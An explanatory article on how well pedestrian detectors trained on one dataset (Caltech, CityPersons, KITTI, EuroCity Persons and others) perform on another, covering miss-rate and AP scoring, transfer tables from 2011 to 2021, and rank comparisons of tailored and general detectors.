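# How well pedestrian detectors work outside the dataset they were trained on

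## How pedestrian detectors are scored and what a cross-dataset test is

A pedestrian detector is a program that finds people in images, draws a box around each person and gives each box a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance and robotics use these detectors. Researchers develop and rank them on public datasets of images in which human annotators have marked the people. They usually train a detector on one part of a dataset and test it on another, so the camera, the kind of street and the labelling rules stay much the same.

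A detector's results can be very different when the test images come from another dataset. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) reports results for CSP (Center and Scale Prediction), a 2019 detector designed with pedestrian benchmarks in mind. After training on Caltech, a dataset of Los Angeles street scenes, CSP missed 5.0% of people in Caltech's own test images and 43.7% in CityPersons, whose street scenes come mostly from German cities.

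Both numbers for CSP are log-average miss rates, which average its miss rate over a range of settings rather than measuring the share of people it misses at one fixed setting. They cover only people who are fairly large in the image and mostly visible.

### From an image to scored boxes

Current detectors are neural networks. The first part, the backbone, turns the image into a grid of features, and the rest turns those features into boxes. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes a design close to CSP. For each position in the grid, the network estimates how likely it is that a person's centre lies there, how tall that person is, and how far to shift the centre. Faster R-CNN, which detects many kinds of objects, works in two stages. It first uses preset box shapes to pick out regions that might hold an object,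 then classifies each region and adjusts its box.

A detector's raw output usually contains several overlapping boxes for the same person. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any others that overlap it too much, and repeats with the next-highest box that remains. This works less well in crowds, where the boxes of two people standing close together can overlap so heavily that the clean-up may delete a correct detection. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2018) point out in *CrowdHuman* that tolerating more overlap keeps some of those detections but also lets through more false ones.

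### Matching boxes to people

The scorer then compares the remaining boxes with the annotators' boxes. The standard measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a shift of 15 pixels, it falls to about 0.45.

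Most pedestrian benchmarks require an IoU above 0.5. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Detection*, set out the matching procedure that later benchmarks largely follow:

1. Take the detector's boxes in order of confidence, highest first.
2. Match each one to the labelled person it overlaps most, provided the IoU is above 0.5 and that person has no match yet.
3. Count every unmatched detection as a false positive and every unmatched person as a miss.

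The box with the 15-pixel shift therefore counts as two errors, a miss and a false positive, even though it is mostly on the right person. The same thing can happen when two datasets have different rules for drawing boxes. If someone stands behind a parked car and only the top 45% of the body shows, a box around the visible part has an IoU of just 0.45 with a box around the whole body.

Annotators also mark "ignore regions", such as dense crowds where nobody could label individuals. A detection there counts neither for nor against the detector.

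The remaining choice is the confidence threshold, below which the scorer discards boxes. On 100 images with 200 labelled people, a detector might output 155 boxes at a threshold of 0.8, 150 of them correct. It would then miss 25% of the people and make 0.05 false positives per image. At a threshold of 0.3, it might output 240 boxes, 180 of them correct. It would then miss only 10% of the people but make 0.6 false positives per image. Each threshold gives one such pair of numbers, and the pairs trace a curve.

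### Log-average miss rate

The log-average miss rate summarizes the curve of miss rate against false positives per image as one number. It is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine points, spaced evenly on a log scale from 0.01 to 1 false positive per image. The geometric mean of nine numbers is the ninth root of their product.

| False positives per image | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.056 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1 |
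|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 40% | 32% | 25% | 20% | 16% | 13% | 10% | 8% | 6% |

The geometric mean is 15.9%, whereas the ordinary average would be 18.9%. The geometric mean is almost exactly the miss rate at 0.1 false positives per image, and Dollár and colleagues note that the two are usually similar. So CSP's 43.7% roughly means that it misses somewhat over two people in five when the threshold allows one false box in every ten images.

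Because the score is a geometric mean, halving any one of the miss rates lowers it by the same amount. Cutting the first miss rate in the table from 40% to 20% lowers the score to 14.7%, and so does cutting the last from 6% to 3%, although the detector finds 20 more people in every 100 after the first change and only three more after the second.

Dollár and colleagues prefer this measure for uses such as driving because the acceptable number of false alarms per image typically has a limit that doesn't depend on how many people are in view.

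### Average precision and recall

Other studies report recall and average precision. Recall is the share of labelled people that the detector finds, so at any threshold it is 100% minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and higher is better.

There is no formula for converting between AP and miss rate, because precision depends on how many people the images contain. Suppose a detector finds 90% of people and makes 0.1 false positives per image on two datasets. Its precision is 74% if the images average 0.32 people each, and 99.5% if they average 22.6.

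Shao and colleagues scored two general object detectors in all three ways on the same crowded images, with these results for the visible parts of people:

| Detector | Recall | AP | Log-average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 91.5% | 85.6% | 55.9% |
| RetinaNet | 91.0% | 77.2% | 65.5% |

The two have nearly the same recall but differ by eight to ten points on the other measures. The results also include a recall above 90% alongside a miss rate above 50%. Recall seems to count boxes of any confidence, whereas the miss rate allows at most one false positive per image, and these images contain more than 20 people on average.

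AP figures are not always comparable across papers. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) averages precision over eleven recall levels and usually requires an IoU of 0.5. The Wider Pedestrian challenge, described in *WIDER Face and Pedestrian Challenge 2018* (Loy, Lin and colleagues, 2019), averages AP over ten IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, which is much stricter about box placement. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) averages over the same range, but for many kinds of object. Its best training set, the street dataset Cityscapes, gave an average AP of 0.287 across test sets. The numbers alone don't show whether that is better or worse than CSP's 43.7%.

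### The datasets

Seven datasets account for most of the results on pedestrians.

| Dataset | Where the images come from | Camera | Images | People per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Los Angeles | Car | 42,782 | 0.32 |
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | Car | 3,712 | 0.63 |
| CityPersons | 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries | Car | 2,975 | 6.5 |
| EuroCity Persons | 31 cities in 12 European countries | Car | 40,219 (daytime) | About 5 |
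| CrowdHuman | Web searches covering over 40 cities | Mixed | 15,000 | 22.6 |
| Wider Pedestrian (2019) | City traffic and surveillance | Car and fixed | 90,000 | 3.2 |
| COCO (images with people) | Photos from Flickr | Mixed | 64,115 | 4.0 |

Most of these counts come from Shao and colleagues, and most cover only training images, so the full collections are larger. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation* page lists 7,481 training and 7,518 test images. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes 328,000 photos with labels for 91 kinds of object. The 2018 edition of Wider Pedestrian had only 20,000 images, half from surveillance cameras and half from cars.

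The density figures need some caution because sources disagree. In *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) report 1.4 people per training image for Caltech, compared with 0.32 in the table. The table's count leaves out about 50,000 ignore regions, which probably explains most of the gap. For EuroCity Persons, Hasan and colleagues report 9.2, but they appear to have divided the number of people in the whole daytime set by the number of images in only part of it. The totals from Braun and colleagues give about 5 people per image.

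Datasets also have different rules for drawing boxes. CityPersons annotators drew a line from the top of the head to the point between the feet, and software turned it into a box whose width is always 0.41 times its height. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) had already relabelled Caltech this way because many of the original boxes were misplaced. Hasan and colleagues use the corrected labels. EuroCity Persons boxes extend to the outermost parts of the body, with hidden parts estimated, so their proportions vary with the pose. COCO's boxes cover only what is visible. CrowdHuman has separate boxes for the full body, the visible part and the head.

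None of the seven is a dataset of factories or warehouses. Four consist entirely of street scenes recorded from a moving car, and most of the test sets in pedestrian detection research come from those four.

### Which people count

Benchmarks rarely score every labelled person. Hasan and colleagues report separate results for several subsets of people, defined by height in pixels and how much of the body is visible.

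| Subset | Height in the image | Share of the body visible |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 50 pixels or more | 65% or more |
| Small | 50 to 75 pixels | 65% or more |
| Heavy | 50 pixels or more | 20% to 65% |

"Heavy" is short for heavy occlusion, meaning that something hides much of the person. In CityPersons, the heavy subset's visibility range goes down to 0%. Most papers' headline figure is for the reasonable subset, as are the 5.0% and 43.7% for CSP. When CSP is trained and tested on Caltech, its miss rate rises from 5.0% on the reasonable subset to 46.6% on the heavy one, about the same increase as when it moves to another dataset.

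The same pixel limit also corresponds to different distances for different cameras. Dollár and colleagues give an approximation for Caltech's camera that places a person 50 pixels tall about 36 metres away. Feifel and colleagues calculate that a person 22 metres from the car is about 190 pixels tall in CityPersons images, which places a 50-pixel person roughly 80 metres away. The CityPersons test therefore includes people more than twice as far away as the Caltech test does.

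The definition of "reasonable" varies between datasets. For EuroCity Persons, Braun and colleagues set the minimum height at 40 pixels and require that less than 40% of the body be hidden. The best entry on the EuroCity Persons leaderboard, from March 2020, has a log-average miss rate of 4.2% under that definition, so it should not be ranked against CSP's 5.0% on Caltech. Feifel and colleagues object that the reasonable subset can leave out someone standing directly in front of the car. The scores also don't measure other things that matter in workplaces, such as how long a person goes undetected.

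### Cross-dataset tests and two ways to measure a drop

In a cross-dataset test, a detector is trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B, without any training on B. This is usually written A→B. Caltech→CityPersons means training on Caltech and testing on CityPersons, and Caltech→Caltech is an ordinary same-dataset test. In one set of experiments, Hasan and colleagues also use the arrow to mean pre-training on A and then fine-tuning on B.

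A cross-dataset test is a little easier than it sounds. The log-average miss rate is computed from miss rates at nine fixed rates of false positives, and the scorer uses the test set's labels to find the thresholds that produce those rates. When CSP is trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons, its thresholds are therefore set on CityPersons. Someone who picked a threshold on Caltech and kept it for CityPersons could get far more false alarms, or far more misses, than the score suggests.

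How big is the drop, then? For CSP, Hasan and colleagues give all four combinations of training and test set (log-average miss rate, reasonable subset):

| | Tested on Caltech | Tested on CityPersons |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Caltech | 5.0% | 43.7% |
| Trained on CityPersons | 12.1% | 11.0% |

One way is to keep the trained detector fixed and change the test set, which means reading along a row. The miss rate rises by 38.7 points with Caltech training but by only 1.1 points with CityPersons training, so CSP trained on CityPersons appears to work almost as well in Los Angeles as on its own dataset.

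The other way to measure the loss is to keep the test set fixed and change the training set, which means reading down a column. On CityPersons images, training on Caltech instead of CityPersons raises the miss rate by 32.7 points. On Caltech images, training on CityPersons instead of Caltech raises it by 7.1 points, which more than doubles it. So the CityPersons-trained detector, which lost almost nothing by the first measure, is much worse on Caltech images than one trained on Caltech.

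The two measures disagree because CityPersons is the harder test. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele trained three detectors separately on each dataset, and all three did worse on CityPersons. CSP's same-dataset scores differ by 6.0 points. When CSP is trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech, it loses 7.1 points from training on a different dataset but gains 6.0 from the easier images, a net loss of 1.1. When it is trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons, it loses 32.7 points from training on a different dataset and another 6.0 from the harder images, a total loss of 38.7.

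Using the same test set removes the difference in difficulty and is usually the better comparison for questions about training. It still does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar images, because the training sets differ in quality as well as origin. Caltech's training images show 1,273 different people, and CityPersons' show more than 19,000. Some of the 32.7-point gap would probably remain if Caltech's training images were replaced with an equally narrow dataset filmed in Germany.

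A company installing a detector at a new site normally sees only the first kind of drop, from the published score to the detector's performance on its own cameras. To measure the second kind, it would need another detector trained on labelled images from that site.

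## Early transfer tables, 2014 to 2018

Cross-dataset tests used to be rare. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros complained that almost no object recognition papers reported training on one dataset and testing on another. They pointed to one exception, a 2009 pedestrian benchmark led by Piotr Dollár, and later used their project page to list the few others they had heard about.

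They ran the missing test on six collections of ordinary photographs. Their detector, which was much simpler than a neural network, described each image patch by the directions of its edges, a method called HOG (histogram of oriented gradients). A linear classifier decided whether the patch contained a person. For each dataset, they trained the detector on 100 patches with people and 1,000 without, then tested it on 10 with people and 20,000 without. They averaged the results of 20 such runs.

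| Trained on | AP on the same dataset | Mean AP on the other five | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 69.6 | 53.0 | 24% |
| LabelMe | 66.6 | 53.4 | 20% |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 56.3 | 59.8 | −6% |
| ImageNet | 59.6 | 50.4 | 15% |
| Caltech-101 | 100 | 22.7 | 77% |
| MSRC | 74.7 | 34.6 | 54% |
| Mean | 71.1 | 45.6 | 36% |

Each of these drops compares one detector's scores on different test images, so it partly reflects how difficult those images are. The PASCAL detector seems to improve outside its own dataset because MSRC, where it scores 74.8, is easy. On PASCAL's test images, the detectors trained on the other five datasets average 31.9, compared with 56.3 for the one trained on PASCAL. The overall average doesn't have this problem because each dataset is used equally often for training and testing.

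Caltech-101 inflates the average, though. It is a hand-cleaned set of web pictures, unrelated to the Caltech street scenes, and in 2011 Torralba and Efros thought researchers should have retired it long before. Without it, AP falls 26%, from 65.4 to 48.3.

Torralba and Efros suspected four causes: the choice of scenes, the way photographers frame their subjects, inconsistent labels, and the backgrounds a detector learns to reject. To test the last one, they ran each detector on people from its own dataset and background patches from all six datasets. AP for people fell by 22% on SUN09, 21% on PASCAL and 15% on LabelMe, and changed by 7% or less on the others. So a detector can get worse in a new place even if the people there look the same, because the surroundings contain things it never learned to reject.

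### INRIA against Caltech and KITTI

Benenson, Omran and colleagues (2014) made a similar table for pedestrian datasets in *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?* They trained their detector, SquaresChnFtrs, separately on INRIA, Caltech and KITTI, and tested it on those three datasets and ETH. The detector combined 2,048 small decision trees that used edges and colours. INRIA is an older, fairly small set of photographs with carefully labelled people in cities, on beaches and in mountains. ETH consists of street scenes filmed with a moving camera.

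| Tested on | Trained on INRIA | Trained on Caltech | Trained on KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA (miss rate) | 17.4% | 60.5% | 55.8% |
| Caltech (miss rate) | 50.2% | 34.8% | 61.2% |
| ETH (miss rate) | 56.3% | 76.1% | 61.2% |
| KITTI (AP, higher is better) | 38.6% | 28.7% | 44.4% |

Training on Caltech instead of INRIA raises the miss rate on INRIA's images by 43 points, while training on INRIA instead of Caltech raises the miss rate on Caltech's images by only 15. INRIA is also the best of the three training sets for ETH, which none of the detectors had trained on. It is a better training set for KITTI than Caltech is, even though Caltech and KITTI both consist of street scenes filmed from a car. Benenson and colleagues concluded that a few varied pedestrians are better for training than many similar ones.

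Variety is a plausible explanation, but INRIA also has good labels. In a related set of experiments, Benenson and colleagues tuned their detectors on INRIA's test images, which may have inflated the INRIA results. The KITTI column lists 61.19% for both Caltech and ETH, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

The choice of training set mattered more than most improvements to the detector. Training on Caltech instead of INRIA cut the miss rate on Caltech by 15.4 points. Adding extra image features, motion between video frames and information about neighbouring people to the Caltech-trained detector cut it by a combined 12.3 points more, giving the best published result on Caltech at the time.

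### Does the ranking of methods carry over?

Benenson and colleagues concluded that a detector trained on one dataset may do badly on another, but that the ranking of methods stays stable across datasets. Researchers can therefore learn from a method that does well on any of the benchmarks.

The evidence for the second conclusion is thinner and rests largely on a comparison of methods trained and tested on KITTI. SquaresChnFtrs again did well, with an AP of 44.4%, against 38.4% for a standard deformable part model (a detector that scores the whole body together with movable parts) and 45.5% for the best variant of that model. This is some evidence that a good design stays good when retrained on each new dataset, but a company that buys a finished detector needs evidence that the ranking holds without retraining.

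Dollár and colleagues had already tested that more directly. They collected 16 finished detectors from their developers, most of them trained on INRIA, and ran them on Caltech and several other datasets. They called the ranking "reasonably consistent", and the weakest detectors did badly nearly everywhere, but the order near the top changed. One deformable part model had the lowest miss rate on both INRIA and ETH but came seventh on Caltech.

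To test whether the differences were statistically significant, they ranked 14 of the detectors on 28 separate portions of data. One detector came first on 17 of them, though nearly every detector in the better half came first at least once. Of the 28 portions, 24 came from Caltech or from a Japanese dataset that the same group had filmed to match it, so even this test mostly measured consistency between similar datasets. Later evidence gives less support for stable rankings. Hasan and colleagues found that general object detectors overtook most of those tailored to pedestrians in cross-dataset tests.

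### Three training sets and six test sets

*CityPersons* has the fullest of the early tables. Zhang and colleagues adapted a Faster R-CNN to small pedestrians, mainly by adding smaller preset boxes and enlarging the images. The adaptations cut its miss rate on Caltech from 21.0% to 10.3%. They trained it separately on Caltech, KITTI and CityPersons, and tested each version on those three datasets as well as INRIA, ETH and TUD-Brussels, another set of street scenes.

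| Trained on | Caltech test | KITTI test | CityPersons test | INRIA test | ETH test | TUD-Brussels test | Mean of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 10.27% | 10.50% | 46.91% | 11.47% | 57.85% | 42.89% | 29.98% |
| KITTI | 46.86% | 8.37% | 51.21% | 27.53% | 49.00% | 45.28% | 38.04% |
| CityPersons | 21.18% | 8.67% | 12.81% | 10.44% | 35.64% | 36.98% | 20.95% |

All of these are log-average miss rates on the reasonable subset. The Caltech test column uses that dataset's original labels, including the misplaced boxes. With the corrected labels, the miss rate for training and testing on Caltech falls from 10.3% to 5.8%, so the column isn't comparable with CSP's 5.0%.

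Training on Caltech instead of CityPersons makes the detector 34.1 points worse on CityPersons images, while the reverse swap makes it only 10.9 points worse on Caltech images. CSP, a different detector scored on different labels, later showed the same imbalance.

KITTI is the extreme case. On KITTI's images, the CityPersons detector's miss rate is only 0.3 points higher than that of the detector trained there, while the KITTI detector misses about half the people in both Caltech and CityPersons. A KITTI score is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will do elsewhere. The KITTI test may also have been unusually easy, because Zhang and colleagues split its public images at random, so training and test images could come from the same drive.

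The means in the last column don't compare the training sets quite fairly, because each includes one same-dataset test and those tests differ in difficulty. INRIA, ETH and TUD-Brussels were new to all three versions. The average miss rate on those three datasets is 27.7% with CityPersons training, 37.4% with Caltech and 40.6% with KITTI. CityPersons still leads Caltech by about ten points, but its 27.7% miss rate is more than twice its same-dataset figure.

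Zhang and colleagues repeated the full comparison with ACF (Aggregate Channel Features), an older detector that, like SquaresChnFtrs, uses decision trees on edge and colour features. Its mean miss rates were 50.8% with CityPersons training, 59.3% with Caltech and 69.4% with KITTI, which puts the training sets in the same order as before. Faster R-CNN outperformed ACF in all 18 combinations of training and test set.

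Whether ACF or Faster R-CNN degrades more across datasets depends on how the increase in miss rate is measured. When the training set changes from CityPersons to Caltech, ACF's miss rate on CityPersons images rises 39.8 points, from 33.1% to 72.9%, while Faster R-CNN's rises 34.1 points. But ACF's miss rate only about doubles, while Faster R-CNN's becomes nearly four times as high. For someone choosing a detector, the final miss rate matters more than either measure of the increase, and Faster R-CNN's is clearly lower.

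Faster R-CNN's backbone had also been pretrained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection covering many kinds of object, whereas ACF saw only the pedestrian data. The table can't separate the effects of this extra data and the network's design, but together they made Caltech much more useful as a training set. Benenson and colleagues had found that training on Caltech or KITTI was of little use for INRIA, where their Caltech-trained detector missed 60.5% of people. ACF missed 63.4%. Faster R-CNN, with Caltech as its only pedestrian data, missed 11.5%, fewer than SquaresChnFtrs had missed after training on INRIA itself.

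### Pre-training on 31 cities

The detectors in the tables so far had no training on the new dataset. Zhang and colleagues also tried pre-training on CityPersons and then fine-tuning on the new dataset. On KITTI, this cut the miss rate from 8.4% to 5.9%, and from 37.8% to 27.1% for people 30 to 80 pixels tall. On Caltech, it cut the miss rate by about one point.

Braun and colleagues did the same with the 31 cities of EuroCity Persons. They trained Faster R-CNN in several ways and tested it on held-out images from KITTI and CityPersons. In the table, "target" means whichever of those two datasets they tested on, and "the other dataset" means the remaining one. The KITTI figures are for the middle of its three difficulty levels.

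| Training | KITTI, AP (higher is better) | CityPersons, miss rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 72.3 | 17.2% |
| EuroCity Persons only | 68.7 | 22.5% |
| EuroCity Persons, then target | 80.8 | 14.9% |
| The other dataset only | 65.2 | 57.7% |
| The other dataset, then target | 77.5 | 17.2% |

Pre-training on EuroCity Persons raised AP on KITTI by 8.5 points and lowered the miss rate on CityPersons by 2.3 points. On CityPersons, the gain was larger for difficult cases, with the miss rate falling from 38.9% to 30.0% for people who appear small and from 52.0% to 44.8% for those who are heavily occluded. On KITTI's official test set, whose labels are not public, AP rose from 65.9 to 72.6.

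The 17.2% miss rate for training on CityPersons alone is well above the 12.8% that Zhang and colleagues reported. Braun and colleagues attribute the difference to a different definition of the reasonable subset. Under the earlier definition, their detector's miss rate was 12.2%, and pre-training lowered it to 10.9%.

Without fine-tuning, the detector trained on EuroCity Persons did worse than one trained on the target dataset, even though its training set was far larger. The gap was larger in easier cases. On CityPersons it was 5.3 points for the reasonable subset and 1.7 for heavily hidden people, and on KITTI it was 6.9 points of AP at the easiest level and 1.2 at the hardest. This may be because the larger dataset has many more difficult examples, which make up for some of the mismatch between datasets.

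Braun and colleagues concluded that dataset biases, such as different ways of drawing boxes, were still strong enough to make fine-tuning necessary. For a new site, that would mean labelling some of its images. They also credited the gains to the diversity of their data, but EuroCity Persons has several times as many labelled people as CityPersons, so this comparison can't separate the effect of diversity from that of quantity.

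### From the size of a drop to its cause

A transfer table shows how much one detector's performance drops between a pair of datasets, and in which direction. In 2017, anyone choosing between Caltech and CityPersons as training data could use such a table to see which was safer for a detector that would be used elsewhere, even without knowing why.

The reason is much harder to determine from such a table, because any two datasets differ in many ways at once. Zhang and colleagues credited CityPersons' results to its size, its diversity and the quality of its boxes, but the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Simple explanations also have counterexamples. Caltech has many more training images than CityPersons, yet detectors trained on it do worse. KITTI's training images show about five times as many different people as Caltech's, yet detectors trained on KITTI had a higher average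 miss rate than those trained on Caltech on the three datasets new to both.

In the supplement to *CityPersons*, Zhang and colleagues tested how labels affect transfer by training Faster R-CNN twice on the same CityPersons images, first with boxes around only the visible part of each person, then with the full-body boxes described earlier. On Caltech, which also has full-body boxes, the miss rate was 37.5% with the first set of labels and 26.9% with the second. The second set also marked ignore regions, but these accounted for only about one of the seven points gained on CityPersons' own test images. In an ordinary transfer table, the 10.6-point difference on Caltech would have looked like part of the effect of moving from German streets to Los Angeles.

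## The 2021 comparison of top-ranked detectors

The transfer tables from 2014 to 2018 mostly compared training sets, using one or two detectors at a time. In a paper at the 2021 computer vision conference CVPR, Hasan and colleagues compared several detectors that scored well on Caltech or CityPersons, testing each on the other dataset. They concluded that detectors tailored to pedestrians transfer badly, and that a general object detector with no changes for pedestrians "generalizes much better".

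The researchers suggested that the tailored designs transfer poorly because they may be biased towards popular benchmarks, and because the training images show too few people in too few kinds of scene. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, a 2022 survey, treats the conclusion about general detectors as demonstrated.

The paper partly criticized the earlier work of one of its five authors, Shengcai Liao, who had helped develop three of the five tailored detectors in the comparison: ALFNet, CSP and BGCNet.

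### Eight detectors on two datasets

| Detector | Kind | Backbone | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRCNN | Tailored | VGG-16 | Faster R-CNN as Zhang and colleagues adapted it for *CityPersons* |
| Vanilla FRCNN | General | VGG-16 | The same detector without those adaptations |
| ALFNet | Tailored | ResNet-50 | Adjusts preset boxes in several steps |
| CSP | Tailored | ResNet-50 | Predicts each person's centre and height |
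| PRNet | Tailored | ResNet-50 | Refines detections in steps, with partly hidden people in mind |
| BGCNet | Tailored | HRNet | Like CSP, but uses the predicted size to help find the centre |
| Faster R-CNN | General | ResNeXt-101 | The standard two-stage detector with a newer backbone |
| Cascade R-CNN | General | HRNet | Faster R-CNN with several second stages, each improving the boxes from the one before |

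Hasan and colleagues ran same-dataset and cross-dataset tests with Caltech and CityPersons. The CityPersons scores come from its 500 validation images, and all results are log-average miss rates on the reasonable subset. PRNet has no Caltech-trained version.

Both datasets use boxes with the same fixed proportions, so a detector that relies on those proportions, as CSP does, can still do so when it is trained on one and tested on the other. If tailored detectors still lose more performance than general ones in this comparison, the shape of the boxes is not the cause.

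| Detector | CityPersons→CityPersons | CityPersons→Caltech | Caltech→Caltech | Caltech→CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRCNN | 15.4% | 21.1% | 8.7% | 46.9% |
| Vanilla FRCNN | 24.1% | 17.6% | 12.2% | 52.4% |
| ALFNet | 12.0% | 17.8% | 6.1% | 47.3% |
| CSP | 11.0% | 12.1% | 5.0% | 43.7% |
| PRNet | 10.8% | 10.7% | – | – |
| BGCNet | 8.8% | 10.2% | 4.1% | 41.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 16.4% | 11.8% | 9.7% | 40.8% |
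| Cascade R-CNN | 11.2% | 8.8% | 6.2% | 36.5% |

BGCNet has the lowest miss rate in both same-dataset tests, and Cascade R-CNN has the lowest in both cross-dataset tests. But even Cascade R-CNN misses more than a third of people when trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons.

### How much each detector loses

The first two columns of the next table show the losses, in percentage points, with the test set held fixed, and the last column shows them with the detector held fixed.

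| Detector | Caltech test: CityPersons training instead of Caltech | CityPersons test: Caltech training instead of CityPersons | CityPersons-trained detector: Caltech test instead of CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRCNN | +12.4 | +31.5 | +5.7 |
| Vanilla FRCNN | +5.4 | +28.3 | −6.5 |
| ALFNet | +11.7 | +35.3 | +5.8 |
| CSP | +7.1 | +32.7 | +1.1 |
| PRNet | – | – | −0.1 |
| BGCNet | +6.1 | +32.6 | +1.4 |
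| Faster R-CNN | +2.1 | +24.4 | −4.6 |
| Cascade R-CNN | +2.6 | +25.3 | −2.4 |

In the first two columns, each general detector loses less accuracy than every tailored one. On Caltech images, the miss rates of FRCNN, ALFNet, CSP and BGCNet all more than double when the detectors are trained on CityPersons instead. Cascade R-CNN's rises from 6.2% to 8.8%, which Hasan and colleagues call "comparable", although it is a 42% increase.

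This pattern arises partly because a detector that starts with a poor score has less room to get worse. Vanilla FRCNN's miss rate on Caltech rises by less than BGCNet's but ends up higher, at 17.6% against 10.2%, so the smaller rise is not a reason to prefer it.

ALFNet and Cascade R-CNN make a fairer pair because their miss rates are close when they are trained and tested on the same dataset. ALFNet scores 6.1% on Caltech and 12.0% on CityPersons, and Cascade R-CNN scores 6.2% and 11.2%. These scores give little reason to prefer either detector, but the gap is wider across datasets. When trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech, ALFNet has a miss rate of 17.8% and Cascade R-CNN 8.8%. When trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons, they score 47.3% and 36.5%. The two detectors have different backbones, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring.

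The loss in accuracy looks much smaller in the last column, mostly because Caltech is the easier test. PRNet's miss rate is almost the same on Caltech as on the dataset it was trained on, and all three general detectors do better on Caltech. The seven detectors with all four scores have miss rates 4.7 to 11.9 points lower when trained and tested on Caltech than when trained and tested on CityPersons.

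The paper's discussion also overstates how well plain Faster R-CNN did. Hasan and colleagues write that it beats every tailored detector except BGCNet when trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech, but PRNet also beats it, with a miss rate of 10.7% against 11.8%. They add that Faster R-CNN outperforms BGCNet in cross-dataset evaluation, but it does so only when trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons. Its lead there is 0.6 points, and both detectors miss about two people in five.

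### Does a high rank survive the move?

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For *n* detectors without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between each detector's two ranks.

For the eight detectors trained on CityPersons, these are the ranks on each test set:

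| Detector | Rank on CityPersons | Rank on Caltech | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PRNet | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| CSP | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| ALFNet | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| FRCNN | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Vanilla FRCNN | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 36, so the correlation is 1 − 216/504, or about 0.57. For the seven detectors trained on Caltech, the same calculation gives 0.25.

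With so few detectors, the correlation would have to reach about 0.74 (for eight detectors) or 0.79 (for seven) to be significant at the usual 5% level. So the results are consistent with no relationship between same-dataset rank and rank elsewhere, but also with a fairly strong one.

Hasan and colleagues remark that the ranking of the Caltech-trained detectors on CityPersons is preserved except for vanilla FRCNN. That doesn't match the detectors' order when they are tested on Caltech itself. From Caltech to CityPersons, Faster R-CNN goes from sixth of seven to second, Cascade R-CNN from fourth to first, and vanilla FRCNN stays last. The remark makes more sense as a comparison between the two cross-dataset columns, which have a correlation of 0.82. Vanilla FRCNN is one of the two detectors that move most between them.

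The two same-dataset columns agree even more closely, at 0.96. This fits what Benenson and colleagues found for retrained methods. For a detector used on a new dataset without retraining, success in one cross-dataset test may be a better guide than a same-dataset score.

Nearly all the changes in ranking come from general detectors overtaking tailored ones. The five tailored detectors trained on CityPersons rank in the same order on Caltech as on CityPersons, and so do the three general ones. Among the detectors trained on Caltech, the only change within either group is that FRCNN passes ALFNet on CityPersons, by 0.4 points. On this evidence, a leaderboard would have been a reasonable guide to choosing between two tailored detectors, but a poor one when the choice included a general detector and a tailored one.

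### CSP and Cascade R-CNN with the same backbone

The most obvious problem with the main comparison is that two of the three general detectors have large recent backbones, while most of the tailored detectors have older or smaller ones. The choice of backbone matters a great deal for transfer. Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN on a mixture of web and surveillance images, and it scored 12.8% on CityPersons with HRNet and 16.0% with ResNet-50. Vanilla FRCNN, the general detector with the old VGG-16 backbone, came sixth of eight and last of seven in the cross-dataset tests.

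In the main table, BGCNet is the only tailored detector with the same backbone as Cascade R-CNN, which beats it by 1.4 points on Caltech and 4.9 on CityPersons. To get a second comparison with matching backbones, Hasan and colleagues gave CSP an HRNet backbone and used the daytime images from EuroCity Persons.

| Trained→tested | Cascade R-CNN, reasonable | CSP, reasonable | Cascade R-CNN, small | CSP, small | Cascade R-CNN, heavy | CSP, heavy |
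|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons→CityPersons | 11.2% | 9.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% | 37.0% | 36.7% |
| EuroCity→CityPersons | 10.9% | 11.5% | 11.4% | 16.6% | 40.9% | 38.2% |
| EuroCity→EuroCity | 6.9% | 19.4% | 12.6% | 50.4% | 33.1% | 57.3% |
| CityPersons→EuroCity | 17.4% | 19.6% | 40.5% | 51.0% | 49.3% | 56.4% |
| CityPersons→Caltech | 8.8% | 10.1% | 9.8% | 13.3% | 28.8% | 34.4% |
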